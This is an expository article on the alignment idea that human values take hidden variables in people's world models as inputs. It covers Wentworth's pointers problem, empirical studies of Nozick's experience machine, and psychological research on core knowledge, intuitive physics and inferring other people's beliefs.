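# Human values as functions of hidden variables in people's models of the world

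## The claim that values are about inferred things

Most of what people care about lies outside their direct experience. A parent who hopes that a child abroad is well has to infer it from phone calls and photographs. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on what people value, build on this observation. They claim that human values are functions of hidden variables in people's own models of the world. This matters for alignment because an AI may model the world with different variables.

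*The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020) gave the claim its usual form. It begins with an example in which an AI tries to find out what a person wants by showing them pictures from several possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. None of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world level with a similar one without a genocide, even though they would much rather have the world without it. The ranking depends on what the person believes about each world after seeing some pictures, while the preference is about the worlds themselves, so an AI that learns only from the ranking learns the wrong thing.

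### A world model with three variables

The valuer, meaning the person whose values are in question, has a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it behaves. The valuer uses this model to predict and to plan. A few variables in the model are observables, which the valuer receives directly, as the eye receives light. A few others represent the valuer's own actions. The rest are latent variables, or hidden variables, which the valuer can only infer.

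A causal graph represents such a model. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Here is a small example.

friend's happiness (H) → friend's smile (S) → image on the valuer's retina (I)

Only I is observable. Suppose the valuer starts out 70% confident that the friend is happy; this starting probability, from before any evidence comes in, is the valuer's prior. Suppose also that the valuer expects happy people to smile 80% of the time and unhappy people to smile 30% of the time, out of politeness, and that the image shows a smile exactly when the friend smiles. The image arrives, with a smile in it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

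P(happy | smile) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 0.86

That 0.86 is the valuer's estimate. The friend, meanwhile, is either happy or not.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. This valuer's utility is 1 if the friend is happy and 0 if not. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.86, although the utility itself can only be 1 or 0.

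Suppose the valuer considers telling the friend to smile for a photograph. Decision theorists write do(S = smile) for an action that sets S to "smile" from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. A smile on command is no evidence of happiness, so the probability that the friend is happy stays at 0.7 under do(S = smile). The valuer therefore gains nothing by giving the order if their utility function takes H as its input, but would gain a good deal if it took the image I instead, because the chance of seeing a smile would rise from 65% to 100%.

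People mostly talk like the valuer who cares about H. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) points to the common sentiment of wanting one's spouse to actually be happy, not just look happy. This is some evidence about the inputs to human utility functions, though casual evidence, since it consists of what people say they want.

### Stating the claim

Wentworth's set-up is the same thing at full size. The valuer has a causal graph over variables X = (X1, X2, X3, ...) and chooses the action a that maximizes

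E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

where E stands for the expected value under the valuer's own world model, A for the action variable and u for the utility function. So far this is textbook causal decision theory, the version of decision theory that ranks actions by what they would cause. Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between the valuer and the rest of the world, in order to keep other difficulties out of the way. What he adds is an assumption about the X's. Most of them are latent, and u is mostly a function of the latent ones.

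The raw data of the senses are photon counts at the retina and vibrations in the ear, and hardly anyone has preferences about those. People have preferences about things they infer from the data, such as trees, rocks, cars and other people. The data do not fully determine what these things are like. As Wentworth points out, even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

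*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an explainer on Wentworth and Lorell's research, argues that even a ball in plain view is inferred rather than observed. The brain receives a pattern of light and perhaps some pressure on the fingers, and it infers "this ball" from that pattern and past experience with similar things. The result leaves out nearly all of the data and nearly all of the ball's physical detail. This does not feel like inference because it is so easy that toddlers do it.

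Positing such things helps people make predictions. Objects with bark also tend to have leaves, roots and a branching trunk. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, people model a cluster of correlated traits like this by positing one latent variable behind it, in this case whether the object is a tree. If a child asks why things with bark also have roots, an adult may well answer "because they're trees". Whether or not that is a good explanation, it probably reflects how the adult's model is organized.

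None of this requires that brains literally carry out Bayes' rule or compute expected utilities. On the explainer's reading, Wentworth claims only that a probabilistic model is often a good approximation to what a capable agent does, however its neurons work. The claim about values seems to require even less. Someone's preferences can be patchy or inconsistent and still be about friends and trees, which the person knows only by inference.

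### Why the inputs are hard to place

The inputs to u are high-level things like forests and friends, rather than the complete state of the world down to its particles. People had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and a person who cares about a forest does not care about its molecules as such, even though everything about the forest may depend on them.

The photograph example already counts against another view, that values are about the valuer's own estimates. People care how things are, even when they will never find out. In Wentworth's example, one can prefer that someone who vanished ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never learn whether they are. In a later review of his own essay, he imagines paying to have one's name etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If somebody removed the plaque just before launch, the customer would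 lose something that mattered to them but would probably go on feeling pleased. Expected utility theory allows for such cases. A valuer takes an expectation because the actual utility is unknown at the time of choosing, and the theory does not require that it become known afterwards.

So the inputs would appear to be high-level things as they actually are, but a world model can contain high-level things that do not exist. Wentworth and Lorell give the artificial example of an agent whose world model describes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and whose utility function counts "gliders", a kind of pattern that travels across the grid. If its inputs are connected to a light sensor in an office and its outputs to a motor, the agent will predict badly and do nothing of interest, but it will not break any rule of Bayesian reasoning. The wiring ensures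 that its observables and actions correspond to something real, but nothing in the office corresponds to its gliders. People who care about the happiness of ghosts may likewise care about something that does not exist.

Each of these points is hard to deny, but they are in tension. If people care about how things actually are, the inputs to u are out in the world. But the friends, forests and ghosts that u refers to are variables in a model, and the world need not contain a match for every one of them. Wentworth goes as far as to call talk of his values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function an input of the wrong kind. This is perhaps too strong as a general verdict, and he himself grants that many latent variables do seem to correspond to something. But it does identify the problem, which is that u accepts values of variables in the valuer's world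 model, so anyone who wants to evaluate u on the world itself must first say which parts of the world those variables stand for.

### Caring about people one has never thought of

A more practical worry is that if u depends on the whole world, including billions of strangers, it is not obvious how a human being could maximize it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys a family of such problems. Traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as something outside its environment that can model the environment in every detail. A real agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside a head that is a small piece of that world.

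Wentworth's answer is lazy evaluation, an idea from programming. A program can handle an infinite list in finite memory by storing a rule that generates the entries and computing each entry only when it is needed. World models can work the same way. Wentworth and Lorell give a short program that defines the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1. Read as a causal model, the program describes an infinite graph, because the model keeps calling a new copy of itself. Similarly, a person with a general model of people can apply it to a particular stranger when a question about that stranger comes up, and need not represent the stranger before then.

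The same economy applies to utility. Suppose that u is a sum with one term for each thing the valuer cares about:

u(X) = u1(X1) + u2(X2) + u3(X3) + ...

Let X1 be the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, X2 the state of the valuer's father's collection of old milk bottles, and X3 the valuer's lunch. The valuer is choosing between a lamb karahi (action a) and a burrito (action b), and the choice affects only X3. Every other term then has the same expected value under both actions and drops out of the comparison:

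E[u | do(a)] − E[u | do(b)] = E[u3(X3) | do(a)] − E[u3(X3) | do(b)]

If the karahi is worth 5 and the burrito 4, the karahi is better by 1 whatever the other terms add up to, so the valuer never has to find out their total. The stranger's happiness is still part of u, and u1 no longer cancels if the decision is whether to donate to a clinic in the stranger's neighbourhood.

The argument depends on the empirical premise that most decisions have no predictable effect on most of the world. Wentworth defends it by saying that noise drowns out whatever effects there are. This is plausible for a decision about lunch, but less so for an AI powerful enough to change many things at once, since many terms would then differ between its options and it would have to estimate all of them. Treating values as a sum is also a simplification. Someone who cared about equality between two people would have to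 think about both even when a decision affected only one, though still not about everybody else. The theory of lazy world models also lacks a complete account of how beliefs are updated. Wentworth and Lorell expect new evidence to spread only a short way through a large model (a bird flying past the office window has no bearing on the price of petrol), but they call the exact algorithm an open problem.

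Laziness explains how a limited mind can care about so many things, but it also makes those concerns hard for others to discover. The valuer may never have estimated X1 and so may have no estimate to report, and a choice between two lunches carries no information about u1. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, starts from the same observation that people care about much more than their actions can show. An AI that learns values from behaviour must therefore predict most of them from a limited sample, which he calls the value generalization problem.

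### The pointers problem

Suppose an AI is to maximize u on the valuer's behalf. It could use the valuer's world model, which contains all the X's, but that model may predict poorly, in which case plans made with it will go wrong. If the AI uses a better model of its own, that model may lack some of the X's.

A variable that one agent cares about can be missing from another agent's model even when the two models agree about every observation. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a loaded die. One agent models the rolls as the product of an unknown bias. Another models them simply as a series of rolls with complicated correlations between them, and makes identical predictions. If the first agent cared about the bias, the second could not use the first's utility function unchanged, because the second agent's model has no variable for the bias.

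Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. He asks "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the environment, or in another world model, "correspond to the latent variables in the agent's world-model". He also asks what "correspond" should mean, in terms definite enough to give an AI an objective. The name comes from the valuer's perspective, in which a friend's happiness feels like a thing out in the world that one can learn about, rather than a variable in a model. In that sense the variable acts as a pointer, and the question is what it points to. Wentworth argues that until this is answered, it is unclear even what it would mean for an AI to learn human values. He compares the task to learning to imitate a text-search program without any access to text.

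In 2020 he thought this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He thought it could be solved in some cases but not all. Nothing in the world matches the concept of a perpetual motion machine, for example. But "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could notice it, because examining one tree gives information about the next.

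The pointers problem is closely related to an older problem, ontology identification, which is the task of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to the things a goal refers to. If the goal mentions trees and the AI's model contains only molecules, a person or the AI itself has to work out which arrangements of molecules are trees.

In 2011, Peter de Blanc wrote about "ontological crises", in which an agent replaces its ontology (the set of things and properties in its world model) and must decide what to do with a utility function defined in the old terms. Wentworth took the word "pointers" from Abram Demski's earlier posts on pointers to values, but was not certain that they both meant the same thing by it. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) treats the pointers problem as a cluster of related problems and credits Wentworth with articulating one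 of them in a way that nobody quite had before.

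## Evidence that people value more than their experiences

The examples of the vanished acquaintance and the plaque in space mainly persuade readers who already believe that people can care about things they will never observe. A sceptic could reply that people care only about their own experiences, and mention friends and plaques because these tend to bring good experiences. The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment that separates caring about experiences from caring about the things that usually bring them. Researchers have since tried versions of it on students, online workers and professional philosophers. The results are mixed, but they support the sceptic's view less than some of the researchers think.

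### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate someone's brain to make them think they were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while they were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, they do not know that they are in a tank. Nozick also dismisses two reasons for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and a few moments of distress beforehand are minor compared with a lifetime of bliss.

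Nozick still expected readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought there was no answer to whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines people to a world that other people made up, and cuts them off from anything deeper. He then imagined further machines that would supply what the first one lacked. A "transformation machine" turns people into whoever they would like to be, and a "result machine" produces any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He found these disturbing too, because they live people's lives for them. He concluded that perhaps people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

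Suppose a person's utility function depends only on the whole course of their future experiences. The experience machine would give them better experiences than ordinary life, since they get to choose them, so this person would plug in. Anyone who believes the machine would work as described and still refuses must have a utility function that depends on something besides those experiences.

### Wellbeing, preferences and hidden variables

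Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about wellbeing, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, names more than two dozen writers who treat it as a knockdown argument. But what people want can differ from what is good for them. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who surveys the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that most people value wealth, but this doesn't mean that those who don't are mistaken. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, which holds that so many people value reality for its own sake because it really is valuable. On that reading, any good rival explanation of why people refuse the machine weakens the case against hedonism.

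The claim that people's preferences range over more than their experiences needs much less support. It is a claim about psychology, and for anyone who refuses on the stated terms, it follows directly from the short inference above. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, uses "utility" for whatever an agent wants, whether or not getting it would be good for the agent. The notes give the easily imagined example of a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Someone who thinks that people only ever pursue their own pleasure has to say that she mistakenly expects to be better off that way. This could be true of human beings, but it would need evidence.

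Refusing to enter the experience machine is evidence that some inputs to a person's utility function are unobserved. In the tank, electrodes can produce the image of a friend's smile without any friend. Someone who would rather have the friend, knowing that the image would be the same either way, must value something behind the image that they can only infer. But the refusal isn't evidence that these inputs are latent variables in the person's world model rather than things in the world, such as the friend, because someone with either view of what they care about could refuse.

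In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick gives a case that doesn't involve the experience machine. He describes someone who is proud of their art and happy with their family, but doesn't know that the critics are only pretending to admire the work, that their spouse has secret affairs, and that their children detest them. Nozick says few people would wish this life on their own child, however good it feels. The case fits the claim about hidden variables more closely than the machine does, because each deception concerns one thing that the person has inferred wrongly. Nozick did not base his view of the good life on people's desires, though, because he held that connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it.

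### Entering the machine and leaving it

Nozick guessed how people would answer his question. In 2012 Weijers, then at Victoria University of Wellington, put it to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of the 79 who answered (84%) chose reality. That is about as many refusals as Nozick expected, and the dispute is over what explains them.

A leading alternative explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. Readers of Nozick's scenario believe they already live in reality, so they may refuse to plug in because they dislike upheaval. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 testing this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard ran such a test in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his vignette, which *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, someone tells participants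 that they have mistakenly been living in a machine meant for another customer. They can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real life.

The answers depended heavily on what life outside the machine was like. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, 50% stayed. Another version stressed that life outside was nothing like the life the participant knew, and 59% stayed. The encyclopedia article gives 13% as the share who chose reality when the question was reversed, but that figure comes only from the prison version, where 3 of 24 people chose reality. Explaining that result hardly requires a bias, since people would want to avoid prison anyway.

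The Monaco version is more telling. Half of the participants turned down both reality and a fortune, which suggests that reluctance to change one's life strongly influences these answers. That reluctance does not seem to be the whole explanation, because 59% stayed in the machine when De Brigard stressed the change, while 84% of Weijers's students stayed in reality. The comparison is rough, since the samples and the wording differ. De Brigard's design also has the opposite fault to Nozick's. As Rowland (2017) observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, it makes the machine the status quo, so any bias towards the status quo favours the machine.

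Staying put is also not obviously irrational. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people leaving De Brigard's machine would lose everyone they know, and *Experience machine experiments* describes a later survey designed to test whether attachment to existing relationships explains De Brigard's results. If it does, those results are harder to interpret than either side has allowed. A participant who stays for the sake of friends may value the feeling of having friends, but they may equally think of the people in the machine as real people they would be abandoning. In that case, they are choosing based on a hidden variable and are merely wrong, or unsure, about its value.

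### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to build a version of the experience machine thought experiment in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Participants were asked what would be best for Boris himself, setting aside the effects on anyone else. Of those who answered, 54.5% said that he should choose the machine. Rowland gives the sample as 82 people, but from Weijers's notes it seems to have been 77, which fits the percentage better (42 out of 77). With a sample of that size, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

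An earlier pair of surveys from 2011 gives some idea of how much the status quo contributes. When Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, 75 of 124 students (60%) wanted him to connect. When he had not, 45 of 93 (48%) did. The 12-point difference is on the edge of statistical significance. It weakens Nozick's evidence but is far from explaining all of it.

Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states make a life go well. The result seems to give stronger support to the claim that people have preferences about more than their experiences. About 45% of the students thought that Boris should give up the machine life, even though it was vastly more enjoyable and they had no stake in the matter. Anyone who took the question as written and believed that only experiences count would have had no reason to give that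 answer.

Rowland pointed out that those who chose the machine for Boris might also value reality, and simply think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this reading, since far more people preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of these, 73 (90%) chose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

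Buscicchi has two objections to this study. The first is that Rowland offered no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a hedonist should give. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said anything like this. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the two boxes. This reply seems adequate. The second objection, which Buscicchi calls the freebie problem, is harder to answer. People in Rowland's story give up nothing by choosing reality, so someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose it, just in case. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much people value reality, though it does show that very few of them are certain it has no value.

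More recently, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino and Bolte left out the machines and had participants choose on behalf of someone whose beliefs did not match the facts. 42% of participants treated the person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22% treated it as a matter of belief alone, and 29% gave weight to both. So about seven in ten cared how things actually were. If the answers of the 22% reflect what they want for themselves, the claim that values take hidden variables as inputs fits most people but not everyone.

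Smaller changes to the story can also affect people's answers. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. As Buscicchi points out, the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it still has real friends, and any novel they write is real. The rise need not mean that people had been objecting to tanks and electrodes, since it is about what one would expect if many of those who refuse the machine do so because it replaces the world.

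David Bourget and David Chalmers, in their 2020 PhilPapers survey, found that about 77% of philosophers would also refuse to enter the machine, while 13% would enter. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers handle such cases better than other people do and found them only slightly more consistent from one version to the next, so their answers should not count for much more than the students'.

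### The hedonist's replies

Many people who refuse to enter the experience machine don't accept the scenario as described. When Weijers asked his students for their reasons, about 34% of those who refused gave one that conflicted with the scenario, such as a worry that the machine might break down. He attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, such as calling the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi doubts that this is fair, because Nozick himself objected to the machine's artificiality. A further 9% disliked the idea of coming out every two years. In Löhr's study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the case in similar ways, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

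These fractions are large, but excluding these people does not remove the majority. If we discard all three groups in Weijers's study, and assume they do not overlap, about 31 refusers remain against the 13 students who chose the machine, so roughly 70% still prefer reality. This estimate takes people's stated reasons at face value, which Weijers warns against because people may not know the true cause of their snap judgements.

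Other hedonists grant that people understand the case but doubt that their intuitions about it are good evidence. Rawlette (2010) argues that a worry can still affect people's intuitions after a philosopher stipulates it away, and that the machine may seem less repellent once someone fills in the concrete details that would make the worry irrelevant. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements influence the intuitions. A life in the tank contributes nothing to anybody else, so readers may call it worse for the person living it when they are really objecting to its selfishness. This is a sensible defence of hedonism about wellbeing, but it supports the claim about preferences, because someone who refuses the machine in order to be of use to other people wants something besides their own experiences.

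The remaining reply is that pleasure explains the preference for reality. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. Rawlette adds that a person may get more pleasure out of life by treating other things as ends in themselves, so hedonism can itself recommend valuing them that way. Both suggestions are somewhat plausible, but they concern where a preference comes from, while the inputs to the utility function depend on what the preference is for. A woman may have come to love her daughter because doing so was rewarding, and still want her daughter to be safe, not just want to believe that she is. Rawlette concedes nearly everything Wentworth needs about what preferences are for.

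Some people may refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine only to avoid the distress of deciding to do it, just as some people put off going to the dentist. A hedonist could go further and claim that all refusals are like this, and that people only ever want pleasure. Nozick's remark about the deceived parent is a problem for that claim. The parent takes pleasure in his family's love because he thinks they love him, and it is hard to see why that belief would please him if he did not already care about being loved.

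### What a hypothetical choice can show

None of these participants expected to enter a machine. Smith argued that surveys on the subject are bound to fail for this reason, since respondents cannot take on the state of mind of someone about to make the choice. Buscicchi answers that being calm helps people judge what is valuable. Which of them is right depends on how the answers are used. Survey answers are better evidence of what people want on reflection than of what they would do if offered a working machine, when fear or misery might decide the matter. What people want on reflection is also closer to what we need to know to identify the inputs to a utility function.

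Depending on the wording, anywhere from about 13% to over 90% of participants choose reality, so no single figure measures how much people care about it. Most of the samples are also small and come from English-speaking universities. An exception is Inglis's *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (2021), a study at a university in China. Only 5.3% of its participants thought that a world where every sentient being was plugged into a machine for pure pleasure would be a good future to aim for. But the question was about a whole world, so answering it could involve moral judgements about everybody in it.

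In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) offers some evidence from actual behaviour. Users of virtual environments such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But those users know that they are in a simulation, and many of the characters they meet are controlled by real people. A better parallel would be a user who did not mind learning that all their friends there were automated.

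### Originals and duplicates

In *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could copy any object. Children who had an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy that they slept with, were less willing to accept a copy of it than other children were to accept a copy of a favourite toy. As far as the children could see or feel, the copy was identical to the original and differed only in its history.

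Habit could explain part of this result. People tend to value things more once they own them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a buyer who is indifferent between a red mug and a blue one but, after taking the red one, will not swap it for the blue one plus a pound. Hood and Bloom's other experiment avoids this problem because it used objects that did not belong to the children. Many children valued an item more than its copy if they had heard that it once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. They showed no such preference when the original was valuable for a different reason, as they would have if they were suspicious of copies in general.

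Later work extended the finding to adults. In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Bloom ran five experiments with hypothetical stories in which somebody duplicates an original work. Participants valued the original more, partly because they saw it as a unique creative act and partly because the artist had touched it. Adults may also value originals because they sell for more. Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Bloom examined this possibility in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (2011). Expected demand from other buyers partly explained what people would pay for a celebrity's belongings, but physical contact with the celebrity mattered more.

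A hedonist can still say that the owner of an original enjoys knowing that it is the original. The experiments cannot rule this out, because everyone in them knew which object was which when they chose. But the enjoyment would depend on a belief about the object's past, and the owner could not detect a secret swap by examining the object. Some psychologists think that people treat an original as having a hidden nature, left by its past, that a copy lacks. If so, a blanket's history would be one of several unobservable things that even young children posit.

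## Which hidden variables people posit

Much of the psychological evidence about which unobservable things people posit comes from infants, who have had little time to learn from experience. The most influential account of what infants start with is the theory of core knowledge, which the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed since the 1980s. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that the mind begins with a handful of systems, each of which deals with one kind of thing, rather than with a single all-purpose learning device or thousands of specialized ones.

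### Core knowledge

| System | What infants represent | A typical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that hold together, move on continuous paths and affect each other only by contact | About three objects at a time |
| Agents | Goals, and efficient ways of reaching them | Three-month-olds do not know which goals people are likely to have |
| Number | The approximate size of a set | Newborns can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
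| Places | Distances and directions of the surrounding surfaces | Disoriented toddlers ignore a brightly coloured wall |
| Social partners | Who engages with whom | Newborns attend equally to the gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep |

*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), a summary of Spelke's 2022 book, places these systems between perception and belief. They run automatically, as vision does, but they deal with things nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or another person's intentions. Such hidden things are latent variables in the sense of the pointers problem.

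The list is not settled. In 2007 the system for social partners was a tentative fifth, for sorting people into "us" and "them". By the time of her book, Spelke thought that it represents people as beings who share experiences and form lasting relationships. She had also added a sixth system, for the forms and functions of particular kinds of object, perhaps especially trees and other plants. A system mainly for plants would fit well with Wentworth's favourite example of a latent variable, which is a tree, but Spelke calls the sixth system the least studied.

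### The rotating screen

Infants cannot report what they believe, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. Infants tend to look less at an event as it becomes familiar, and longer when something changes. *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* (2009) describes the most widely used version of the method, in which infants see one event that fits an expectation and another that violates it. If infants reliably look longer at the violation, and the controls are good, they probably had the expectation.

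The classic example is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about eight months do not search for hidden objects, and concluded that they cannot represent objects they can't see. But searching also takes planning and coordination, which young infants may lack. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a test that required only looking. They showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or, impossibly, kept swinging through the space the box occupied.

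The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. Boredom alone would have had the opposite effect, because the impossible event repeated the full swing they had already tired of. This suggests that the infants believed the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, then tried a similar procedure with younger infants.

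However, infants who have not finished taking in an event may prefer to see more of it rather than something new, and in this experiment the impossible event was also the one with the familiar movement. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) tested whether impossibility or familiarity explained the longer looking. Each of the 36 infants first watched one of three events: a full swing of the screen with no block, a 120-degree swing up to a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. Every infant then saw all three, plus a 120-degree swing with no block. The paper concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked. If so, the rotating-screen experiment provides no evidence about whether infants represent hidden boxes.

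This is a serious objection to one famous experiment, but the case for core knowledge of objects does not depend on that experiment. In a study by Spelke and Philip Kellman, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. They then saw either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. When the visible ends of the original rod had moved together, the infants reacted as though they had seen one connected rod. When the rod had stayed still, they showed no sign of expecting either. This study uses infants' preference for novelty as part of its method. The two pieces match what was visible at least as well as the whole rod does, so they should seem new only to an infant who had filled in the hidden middle.

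Some of the evidence about social knowledge is weaker. Infants tend to look at and reach for a puppet that helped another puppet, and many psychologists have interpreted this as an early preference for kindness. Spelke doubts this interpretation because the helper also produced a more interesting outcome by ending a series of failures. Reports that newborns imitate adults have been controversial for decades, and she accepts that only mouth and tongue movements have given reproducible results.

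### Physical objects

Older children and adults build on these beginnings with what psychologists call intuitive theories, which are causal models people use without having studied the subject. For example, people can see at a glance that a stack of dishes is about to topple. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people do this with an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. In their account, the brain turns the image into a rough three-dimensional layout, simulates how the layout changes in small time steps under approximate physical rules, and reads off the result.

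Their computer model of this process starts from the actual arrangement of the blocks and adds three quantities that an observer cannot see. The first, σ, measures how unsure the observer is about where each block is. The second, φ, is the strength of any stray force, such as a breeze or a bump. The third, μ, is the ratio between the masses of heavy and light blocks. The model generates several versions of the scene, s1 to sK, with the blocks shifted slightly, and simulates each one. Its answer to "will this tower fall?" is the average share of blocks that come down:

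[f(s1) + f(s2) + ... + f(sK)] / K

where f(s) is the share that falls in version s. If five runs give 0, 0.3, 0, 0.6 and 0.1, for instance, the answer is 0.2, which corresponds to a fairly stable tower.

Thirteen people rated the stability of 60 towers of ten blocks. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's predictions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.64 when the researchers removed the noise and simulated each tower exactly as it stood. One tower was delicately balanced and would have stayed up, but people rated it among the least stable. The noisy model also wrongly predicts that it will fall, because almost every slightly shifted version of that tower does.

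Another experiment by Battaglia and colleagues tested whether people take mass into account. Some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and only their colour showed which. The towers came in pairs with identical shapes but different arrangements of heavy and light blocks. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.80 when it included mass and 0.63 when it treated all blocks as equally heavy. So participants seem to have inferred mass from colour and used it to predict the fall, as a causal model with a latent variable would suggest.

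It is less clear that people judge stability by running simulations. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* discusses an older theory that people learn rules from experience and apply them to scenes that look similar. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table will expect a half-supported plate to fall too. Battaglia and his co-authors found that combinations of geometric features, such as tower height, predicted people's judgements less well than simulation did, but other rules might do better. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* keeps the simulations but puts the uncertainty in the direction of gravity instead of the positions of the blocks. A good fit to people's judgements therefore leaves some doubt about which hidden variables produce them.

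### Other people's minds

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), people watched an animation of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to his campus, but it has only two spots for them to park. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, and a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

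Viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although the scene contains no Mexican truck. To explain his walk, they posit a variable in his world model (which truck is in the far spot) and suppose that he was wrong about its value. They also suppose that he wanted the truck itself, since believing that it was there did not satisfy him. Ordinary observers therefore already think of other people roughly as Wentworth describes them.

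The researchers' model of the viewer begins with a theory of how a sensible person acts and reasons backwards from the action, a method known as inverse planning. It takes in the map and the student's path. For a single step, it applies Bayes' rule as follows:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B1, D) × Pr(B1 | P, B0) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B0, D, S)

A is the action, D the student's desires, P his percepts (what he sees) and S the situation. B0 is his belief before looking, B1 is his belief afterwards, and B stands for the two together. ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor on the right-hand side is the viewer's prior. The other factors are the probabilities that the student sees P in situation S, that seeing P changes his belief from B0 to B1, and that someone with belief B1 and desires D would take action A. Walking takes a little effort, so a detour is evidence that he expected something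 worth the walk.

Sixteen people rated the student's beliefs and desires in 73 such scenarios. The researchers compared their average ratings with the full model and three simpler ones.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules based on movement alone | 0.62 | 0.77 |

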